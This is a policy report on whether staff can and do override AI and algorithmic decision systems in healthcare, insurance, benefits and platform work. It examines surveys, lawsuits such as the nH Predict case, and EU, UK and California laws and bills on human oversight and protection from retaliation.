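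The odds that caseworkers would depart from the default were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model predicts that staff will use limited overrides early when gains are fairly equal. But households that wait over a weekend may also be worse off by Monday, which would increase departures even if staff weren't rationing them, and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations with their data. The data also don't show how staff behave under an official quota, because the researchers inferred the limit from the supply of places.

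### When nurses cannot change the output

Forbidding overrides takes no staff time at first. It can be sensible if staff have no relevant information that the system lacks and appeals are quick. Nurses often report working under such a rule where neither condition seems to hold.

In a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, reported by Becker's Hospital Review, 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 percent said they could not override it at all.

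National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed over 2,300 of its members in early 2024. It reported that 40 percent of nurses in facilities that score patients' risks or readiness for discharge could not change the scores. In facilities where devices capture images and sound to assess pain or wounds, 29 percent could not change the assessments. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* gives the 40 percent as a share of all respondents, which makes the problem look more widespread than the union's figures do. The survey is weak evidence of what hospitals in general allow today, because it is more than two years old and its respondents belonged to a union that was campaigning against these tools.

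If a risk score is only advisory, a nurse who cannot change it can still override it by treating the patient differently. But if the score determines how many nurses work the next shift, changing it may be the only way to override it. Half of the respondents said their employer used software to measure how ill patients were and predict how much nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69 percent said the result did not match their own assessments.

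Authority to override can move away from the ward, as it did with Timpani, the scheduling software that HCA Healthcare, the largest US hospital chain, developed with the technology company Palantir. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a summary of reporting by Wired, nurses said some local managers could at first edit Timpani's schedules. Staff now have to flag problem shifts to a central team at headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to them. Two nurses who are also union leaders said when the team refuses, attempts to swap shifts succeed only about half the time.

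In their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Wells and Park examine Timpani, the patient-monitoring device Oxevision, and AI charting software from the health records company Epic. They argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that nurses in the study said Timpani had made them work six shifts in a row. Wells and Park draw on focus groups, which can show how a tool causes trouble but not how often.

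HCA says that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final scheduling decisions. This fits the nurses' account if those leaders do not work on the ward being scheduled. HCA also says that Timpani schedules nurses on only 1 percent of the days they request off, while a nurse in Missouri said that nearly everyone at her facility had been assigned such a day within a year. Both could be true. If each requested day had an independent 1 percent chance of being scheduled, a nurse who requested 100 days off would have a 63 percent chance of being scheduled on at least one. The rate at the Missouri facility could also be well above the company's average.

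Some HCA staff like Timpani. A nurse coordinator who draws up schedules for a small neonatal team told HCA's own magazine that it makes changes easier, because she can make them electronically from anywhere. Her role in scheduling may explain why her experience differs from that of nurses who only receive a schedule. An HCA executive credits Timpani with greatly reducing the hours managers spend on scheduling, but that saving has to be weighed against the time nurses say they spend appealing schedules and trading shifts. A central team may also apply rules more evenly than 130 hospitals would.

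Other hospitals and vendors reply that people remain in charge. Kaiser told Healthcare Brew that its AI tools do not make medical decisions. Palantir has emphasised that its customers are responsible for data, policies and decisions. Epic told Tone Madison, a Wisconsin news outlet, that nurses' input is central to how it develops its systems. None of the three companies said in these replies who on a given shift can change an output, or how long that person takes to answer.

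### Rank, licence, closeness or record

Giving the most senior person the authority to override is simple, but that person may not know the case well. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an emergency department in Nevada where a sepsis alert led the charge nurse, who directed the other nurses, to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Adam Hart, the nurse examining her, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard them and ordered a drug to raise the woman's blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

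Hart was closest to the patient and had the decisive fact, but the physician had the authority to order a different treatment. A professional licence is a reasonable basis for authority when an override means choosing an alternative that requires training. Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC, a hospital system in Los Angeles, won authority on this basis when the hospital system introduced Clairvia, a program that rates how much care patients need. Hwang reports that they were about to picket when management conceded in a memo that only licensed registered nurses have the final say on nursing hours. This arrangement combines licence with closeness to the patient, since the nurses wanted those at the bedside to decide. Even so, a nurse who disagrees with the program has to invoke the memo, and the hospital has to find the extra staff.

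Research on nurses' notes supports giving weight to staff's closeness to the patient. CONCERN, a warning system built by a team at Columbia University, scores patients by how often nurses check on them and what they write. Becker's Hospital Review reports that extra checks and notes such as "seems off" correlated strongly with later deterioration, and that in initial results the system gave warning five to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* reports that the system has since reduced deaths in a multisite randomised trial. This is evidence that nurses notice useful signs early, though the trial tested a warning system and not nurses' overrides.

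Being close to the situation does not help if the staff member defers to the AI. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

Authority to override could instead depend on each person's record of accuracy, since some decision-makers are much better than others at spotting exceptions. But most employees override too rarely to have a reliable record. If 14 of a caseworker's 20 overrides proved right, her long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 percent. She could also protect her record by overriding only in the most obvious cases and leaving alone decisions she only suspected were wrong. New staff would have no record, although the office could ask them to note when they would have overridden the AI, then check those cases later.

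An institution can avoid choosing a single basis for overrides by separating the power to pause an output from the power to replace it. Anyone close enough to see a problem could pause the output, and someone with the right licence or authority would then decide what to do. Hart's refusal worked as such a pause, but only because a physician happened to be within earshot. In a benefits case, the claimant should keep receiving payments while staff check the paused output. When sepsis is possible, delay can itself do harm, so a physician should come to the bedside as soon as a nurse pauses the output.

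## Legal duties and protections for staff who disagree with the system

Data protection, AI and employment laws partly determine what authority an institution must give its staff. They require a person to be involved in some decisions, and several specify what that person must be able to do. Most of these laws are meant to protect claimants, job applicants or patients, and few protect employees who disagree with the system.

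### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply high-risk systems and on institutions that use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring and dismissal, eligibility for public benefits, the pricing of life and health insurance, and emergency triage of patients.

Article 14 requires a supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop it safely. Article 26 requires the institution using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

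A working override button might satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but Article 26 also requires someone with the authority to use it. If a hospital lets a nurse override an alert only after a physician agrees, the physician is arguably the one with oversight, so the hospital has to make sure the physician is trained and available.

Neither article prevents an employer from punishing someone who overrides the system. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but a caseworker who overrides the system to restore a payment has not reported a breach.

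These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until the duties apply, a benefits office that gives nobody the power to override its AI does not breach Article 26, although it may breach data protection law.

### When human involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. When an institution relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view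 and contest the decision.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an institution cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee approve every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. A system that looks like a decision aid can therefore fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if others rely on it heavily.

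The UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. For other data, Article 22C lets an institution leave the decision to a system if the institution tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

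The UK now permits automated decisions in more cases, so an institution has less reason to pretend that a person made them. It still has to identify correctly which decisions are automated. The ICO suspects that some employers wrongly believe their recruiters make the decisions. These employers may never offer rejected candidates the safeguards they are entitled to.

### The review that Uber could not prove was real

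Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers in the UK and Portugal for alleged fraud. The drivers challenged this in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, arguing that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023 and described the human involvement as not much more than a purely symbolic act.

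The appeal court was not persuaded that Uber's staff had any real influence on the outcome. Uber had a team that handled such cases but could not show what it had contributed to these ones. The company had not made the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge clear, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

A reviewer may rarely override a system because its outputs are mostly right, so a low override rate would not prove that her review is symbolic. Better evidence is what she examined, whether she heard from the person affected, and whether she had the power to reach a different result. Staff who can approve a decision but not change it lack that power, however carefully they read the file.

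### Reviewers the employer may not punish

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies, such as Uber, that organise work through an app. It goes beyond the GDPR by protecting the people who review automated decisions as well as the workers under review. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough people to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override decisions. It protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

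Under Article 11, a worker can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Reviewers are therefore likely to face regular requests to overturn the software's decisions, which makes their job protection more important.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, a reviewer generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Even in countries that met the deadline, the protection applies only to digital labour platforms, so it doesn't cover a nurse or benefits officer who overrides an AI system.

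### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, lending and housing. Businesses already using the technology for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

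For the involvement to count, a person must

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review the output together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception applies if the business lets people appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

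This is a more precise test than "meaningful" involvement, and an employer could use it as a checklist. But the rules apply to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, so they do not cover public benefits offices. They also do not stop a company from marking a recruiter down for using her authority to reject a score.

### Two California bills signed in September 2026

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on human judgement and AI at work and vetoed a third. The three were among nine AI bills that unions had pressed him to approve, and the unions won seven of them, Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

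The enacted text of AB 1979, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from using AI to carry out a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in carrying one out. Like most California laws signed this year, AB 1979 should take effect on 1 January 2027.

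Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists and social workers, described a spring version that would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the AI's output. The enacted version requires only that the professional be able to decide differently. A doctor who follows every recommendation without thinking would have broken the earlier rule, but her hospital may comply with the enacted one. The California Hospital Association, the hospitals' trade body, ended up neutral on the bill, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

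The law could help a nurse in the position Melissa Beebe described, who believes she must follow a sepsis alert unless a physician approves an exception. She could argue that the hospital has not preserved her independent judgement. The hospital could answer that asking a physician is a reasonable part of exercising that judgement, and the law's text does not settle the point. The law is less likely to help nurses who object to scheduling software, because it covers systems that aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care.

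AB 1979 has no clause against retaliation. Medical boards can act against physicians who violate this law, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A nurse whose hospital disciplines her for an override has no complaint procedure or compensation under AB 1979.

SB 947 concerns decisions about the employees themselves. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision using relevant supporting information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), from the law firm CDF Labor Law, adds that workers must receive notice and access to data in those cases. While the bill was still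 before the legislature, Allwork.Space reported a start date of 1 July 2027.

To meet the duty to corroborate, the reviewer needs evidence apart from the system's output, so a signature alone is not enough. Under an earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)*, an employer also could not use an output that it was unable to corroborate or that the reviewer found inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

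Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) reports that the bill lost an appeals process for workers, a right to sue to make employers comply, and its coverage of contractors along the way. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties. Much will depend on how employers distinguish relying "primarily" on software from merely consulting it, because an employer that says it only consulted the software has no duty to corroborate.

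SB 947 may indirectly protect staff who override an AI. Suppose a call centre's software lowers an agent's score whenever she departs from its recommendations, and then proposes a formal warning. A manager relying mainly on that score would have to look for other evidence, such as the customers' files, which might show that the agent was right.

### Why Newsom vetoed protection for overrides

AB 2575 would have protected healthcare workers directly. The June version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely" on her overriding or relying on an AI system's output. Workers could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. They would still have had to meet the standard of care, the level of care expected of a competent professional.

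The bill also dealt with lawsuits by injured patients. California already prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026) notes. A developer or hospital can still argue that a nurse should have overridden the system and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the defendant's liability. The bill would have ruled out that defence, but defendants could still have presented evidence that the nurse shared the fault.

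Nurses argued that hospitals were pushing them to follow AI while relying on them to catch its mistakes. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called nurses "the last line of defense for our patients" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*. The association's Carmen Comsti told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575*, that a nurse's professional duty includes advocating for patients, including by alerting doctors and the hospital to anything that might harm a patient.

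David Simon of the California Hospital Association objected that, under the bill, a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Liz Ortega, the bill's author, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

The June wording supports Ortega in most cases. Under it, a hospital could have disciplined a nurse for ignoring an obvious symptom, because the discipline would not have rested solely on her overriding a machine. The wording is harder to apply when the override itself was the poor care. If a nurse dismissed a sepsis alert and the patient died, the hospital would say it was disciplining her for negligence, and she would allege retaliation. Somebody would then have to decide whether a competent nurse could have dismissed the alert.

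Newsom said in his veto message that he rejected the bill because it would require the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He gave no reason for rejecting the separate limit on the liability defence.

His objection is strong in the sepsis case, but it does not apply when a manager punishes an override without claiming that the care was poor. Lawmakers could also have sent the clinical question to the nursing board and left the employment question with the Labor Commissioner. Cost was another concern during the summer. Capitol Weekly reported estimates of $3 million to $7 million a year for the commissioner's office and $1.8 million to $3.6 million for the public health department, although some of that was for disclosure rules. Lawmakers apparently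 dropped those rules, since the final title listed in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) no longer included the section that contained them.

California law already prohibits health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality or safety of care. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it said, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. A nurse who reports a faulty alert has some protection, but one who overrides it without reporting it is in a weaker position, so she has a reason to put her concern in writing.

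### The federal Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 US Senate bill published by Senator Ed Markey's office, would go further than AB 2575 in protecting overrides. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require healthcare employers and insurers to let a professional override an AI output in a timely manner if she judges at the time that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up an AI committee that meets at least quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers.

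An employer could not dismiss, demote, discipline or poorly evaluate a worker for making a permitted override. The Labor Department could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could also sue, and a court could award them statutory damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each adverse action.

The federal bill's test for a permitted override partly avoids the problem Newsom raised. California's Labor Commissioner might have had to decide whether an override met the standard of care. Under the federal bill, the main question would be whether the professional, acting within her scope of practice, judged the override appropriate at the time, which employment officials are better placed to decide. But the test also strengthens the hospitals' objection, because it could protect an override that was sincere but badly mistaken. Excluding such overrides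 would mean judging their clinical quality, which requires a clinical expert.

The bill would also prohibit employers from sharing override data about identifiable professionals, except in cases such as malpractice proceedings. That would make it harder for managers to single out staff who often disagree with the AI, but also harder for hospitals to learn whose overrides tend to be right. Hospitals could still review how well the AI performs.

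### Insurance denials reserved for clinicians

Health insurers use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In response, several US states allow only clinicians to refuse approval. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

Washington's SB 5395 bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or limit care, and leaves the final adverse decision to a licensed or qualified health professional, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. Insurers may use AI to assist if it considers the patient's own condition and they periodically review its performance. Utah's SB 319 requires professionals to base their determinations on independent medical judgement instead of AI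 recommendations.

These laws deliberately restrict AI refusals while leaving insurers more freedom to automate approvals, which reach patients faster and do not deny them care. By law, an AI system that recommends a refusal can only be a decision aid, even if the insurer would have preferred to use it as a gatekeeper.

A clinician's signature can still be as symbolic as Uber's review. An insurer can formally meet the requirement while giving a physician only a minute per file or setting a target for agreeing with the software. In the litigation over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, plaintiffs allege that the insurer disciplined staff who departed from the tool's predictions. The federal bill would address that pressure because it covers professionals who make coverage decisions for health plans as well as those who treat patients.

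### Blame for overriding and blame for following

Ortega described a double bind for healthcare workers, who may take the blame for harm if they follow a wrong output but risk retaliation if they override the system. The two risks may not be equal, and the difference can change what an employee does even when she cares about the patient.

Suppose that following a wrong output does the patient 4 units of harm and overriding a right one does 1 unit. A nurse should then override the system when the chance that it is wrong is above 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Now suppose the hospital punishes mistaken overrides heavily, which does her 4 units of harm, but blames her only mildly for following a wrong output, which does her 1 unit. If she gives harm to herself the same weight as harm to the patient, each mistake does 5 units of harm in total, and her threshold for overriding rises to 5/(5 + 5), or 0.5.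 She will then follow the system when the chance of error is between 0.2 and 0.5, although the patient would be better off if she overrode it.

Legal protection changes the threshold in different ways:

| Penalties the law removes | Total loss from a mistaken override | Total loss from following a wrong output | Threshold for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0.50 |
| For mistaken overrides only | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
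| For following wrong outputs only | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |

Removing both penalties brings her back to the threshold that is best for the patient. Protecting her only when she overrides brings her close to it in this example, but the result depends on how much blame she expects for following the system. If she weighted that blame at 16 units instead of 1, this partial protection would lower her threshold to 1/(1 + 20), or about 0.05. She would then override many correct outputs to protect herself.

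The model leaves out negligence. A law that removed every penalty would also protect careless staff, which is why AB 2575 kept the standard of care. The aim is to keep penalties for poor work but stop them from depending on whether the employee agreed with a machine.

Few of the laws and bills protect staff on both sides.

| Law or bill | Power to override | Protection for overriding | Protection for following a wrong output |
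|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for those assigned oversight | None | None |
| GDPR Article 22; UK Articles 22A to 22D | Needed for human involvement to count | None | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, for platforms' reviewers | Yes | Probably, as part of the reviewer's functions |
| California privacy rules | Needed for human involvement to count | None | None |
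| AB 1979 | Facilities must preserve professional judgement | None stated | None |
| SB 947 | Reviewer must corroborate the output | Indirect, if software prompts the discipline | Indirect, if software prompts the discipline |
| AB 2575 (vetoed) | Yes, as state policy | Yes | Yes, from employers; partial in lawsuits |
| Right to Override Act (not passed) | Yes | Yes | None |
| State laws on insurance denials | Clinician makes the refusal | None stated | None |

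A law can make the double bind worse if it requires that staff have the authority to override the AI but does not protect them when they use it. Once a hospital has formally left the decision to the nurse, it can more easily blame her for following a bad recommendation. AB 1979 carries this risk because it confirms that she could have decided differently but does not limit how the hospital or the software company may use that fact against her.

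The GDPR and its UK counterpart also give employers some reason to tolerate overrides. An institution that disciplines staff for departing from the system will find it harder to prove that their involvement is meaningful. A rejected claimant's lawyer could use the disciplinary record as evidence that nobody was free to change the decision. But this pressure gives the employee no right she can enforce, and it may come too late to save her job.

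Even AB 2575 would only have stopped the company that built the system, or the hospital that deployed it, from escaping liability altogether by blaming a nurse who followed a wrong output. A patient could still have sued her, a jury could still have assigned her a share of the fault, and the nursing board could still have acted against her licence.

An institution can remove the penalties it controls without waiting for legislation. It can promise in writing not to discipline staff merely for overriding or following the system's output, and judge them by whether they considered the evidence available at the time. For the promise to work, managers have to keep it when an override goes wrong, and they can't set productivity targets that leave no time to consider the evidence.

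## Cases in which staff almost never overrode

Counsellors in Poland's job centres had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people, but they did so in fewer than six of every thousand cases.

### Polish job counsellors

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to put each unemployed person into one of three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised work. About a third of unemployed people were put in the third profile, which gave them almost no help. Nobody could appeal against a profile. A counsellor could change it, but if she did nothing, the algorithm's result determined what help the person could get.

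The algorithm scored answers to 24 questions. Eight of the answers, such as age and education, came from existing records. The counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview, choosing from a list that the ministry advised her not to show the unemployed person.

*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles. The figure comes from a letter the labour ministry sent to job centres in 2015, so it covers only the early part of the scheme. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 people, and at that rate would have changed one or two of their profiles.

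One reason was that changes took extra work and could be scrutinised. The counsellor had to type a justification, and the ministry could see every change. A message highlighted in green reminded her that the system recorded them all. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question she had to ask. Spending two minutes on a justification would have made that interview almost 40 percent longer.

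Changing a profile could also create more work later. Counsellors might see people in the second profile as often as once a week, but people in the third as rarely as twice a year. One counsellor told the researchers it was a big plus that she did not have to "take care of" people in the third profile, because this left her time for people she could help.

In interviews for *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to contradict it. They attribute this reluctance partly to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. The ministry's handbook, for instance, allowed a counsellor to change a profile when she sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and his answers. That is closer to a hunch than to a fact she could defend in writing, and the rule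 encouraged her to use overrides against people she suspected of lying. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish algorithm, adds professionalism and technology to the policy and organisational influences on oversight. An explanation based only on how people think about machines would miss most of these influences.

Counsellors also influenced profiles without overriding them. The list of reasons why someone might struggle to find work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if she thought it was hygiene. Counsellors at the same job centre also described making sure that homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score. If a counsellor did this by choosing answers that produced that profile, the records would show that she had accepted it.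 The 0.58 percent therefore understates how often staff determined the result, and some of their hidden decisions probably left people worse off.

The government withdrew the algorithm after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled, on procedural grounds, that the scheme violated data protection standards.

### The alleged 1 percent target at UnitedHealth

The US insurer UnitedHealth is the defendant in the lawsuit over nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for members of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. The tool makes its estimate by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients.

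The estates of two patients began the case with a *Class Action Complaint* (2023). They allege that the company set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the days nH Predict projected. They also allege that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections, even when a patient needed more care. Both allegations draw on reporting by the health news site STAT. The industry critic Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the target appeared in naviHealth's internal documents for 2023.

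Such a target would leave almost no room for judgement about an individual patient. If the projected stay is 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. The plaintiffs say Medicare Advantage patients are typically entitled to up to 100 days, and one extra day would meet the target only if the projected stay were that long. Managers may instead have applied the target to the average across many patients. An employee could then approve a longer stay for one patient, but only if others left earlier than projected.

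UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. In 2023 its spokesman called the tool a guide to the care a patient might need, in a statement reprinted by Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot deny it. A coordinator who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors, for a decision. Several US states require a similar arrangement by law.

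The company's account and the plaintiffs' could both be true. A physician could review every denial fairly while the projection still affected which cases reached her and when. If a coordinator's performance rating fell whenever a patient stayed past the projected date, the coordinator would have a reason to stop approving days at that date and refer the case to the physician.

The plaintiffs also claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on appeals, more than 90 percent of which they say ended in a reversal. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the figure cannot be applied to every denial. The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but their source for that is a study of a different kind of insurance. Potter cites figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, when about 12 percent of denials were appealed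 and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. If the successful appeals were right, about 10 percent of all denials were wrong, not counting any errors among the 88 percent that nobody re-examined.

So far, the court has ruled on which claims can proceed and what evidence the company must provide. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims.

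Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins then ordered the company to hand over records of coordinators' and medical directors' evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, she let the company withhold nH Predict's source code and postponed deciding whether the tool determines coverage. The staff records are more useful than the code for understanding overrides because they could show whether anyone lost pay or a job for departing from a projection.

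Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth's reviewers and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because the reviewers and the tool were introduced together, it is unclear which caused the increase.

In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other patients. She expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

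Two other large insurers, Humana and Cigna, face similar lawsuits. The Humana case is a class action over nH Predict. In the Cigna case, plaintiffs allege that the company's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, the doctors cannot have read the files, even if they had the authority to disagree.

### One click to accept

Even without setting a target, an institution can discourage overrides by making them more work than accepting the AI's recommendation. The UK Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), to recommend action on immigration cases. Training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, and reported on by the Guardian in November 2024, showed that officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without giving a reason. The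 Home Office said that the tool made work more efficient and that a person remained responsible for each decision.

These manuals are evidence of how the Home Office designed the process, but not of how often officials rejected recommendations. The design still gives officials a reason to accept recommendations they doubt. The effort adds a term to the earlier rule for when to override, so an official who weighs everything in the same units will do so only when

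p × loss avoided > (1 − p) × loss caused + cost of overriding

where p is again the chance that the output is wrong. If either kind of mistake does 1 unit of harm and writing the explanation costs her the equivalent of 0.4 units, her threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.7. She will then accept some recommendations that she thinks are probably wrong.

The Home Office has good reason to ask for explanations, because they can expose weak overrides and reveal faults in the tool. It could keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also asking for a short reason when officials accept a recommendation. That would take longer, and busy officials might paste in the same sentence every time. Asking for reasons in only a random sample of acceptances would take less time, but officials should not know in advance which cases are in the sample.

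### Why people accept wrong outputs

Targets and paperwork only partly explain why staff rarely override an AI. In experiments, people have accepted poor recommendations even when no employer was threatening to discipline them.

People may check less when a system is usually right. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs. He gave some recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varied the quality of the AI. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the CVs less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on them and were more likely to choose the candidate the AI recommended.

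Staff naturally check less when a system is good. If 95 of 100 recommendations are right, a recruiter who checks them all will find nothing wrong 95 times. But checking less can let through enough errors to outweigh the benefit of a better AI, as it did here. Good systems can therefore coexist with passive staff, and the passivity becomes more dangerous if the system later gets worse.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of their choices.

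The real candidates for each job were equally qualified, so participants could follow a recommendation without picking someone worse. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about what people do when an output is plainly wrong. It does show that reviewing cases one at a time can miss discrimination, because each choice between equal candidates can look reasonable and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many choices.

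People may also fail to intervene when intervention is most needed. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova gave 292 people a prediction task and let some of them adjust the recommendation they received. Being able to adjust it made people 7 percentage points more likely to choose an algorithm over an equally accurate person. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, which made the final decisions less accurate. One possible explanation is that people recognise a bad answer by comparing it with their own rough estimate, so without a good estimate they may not be able to tell a large error from a small one.

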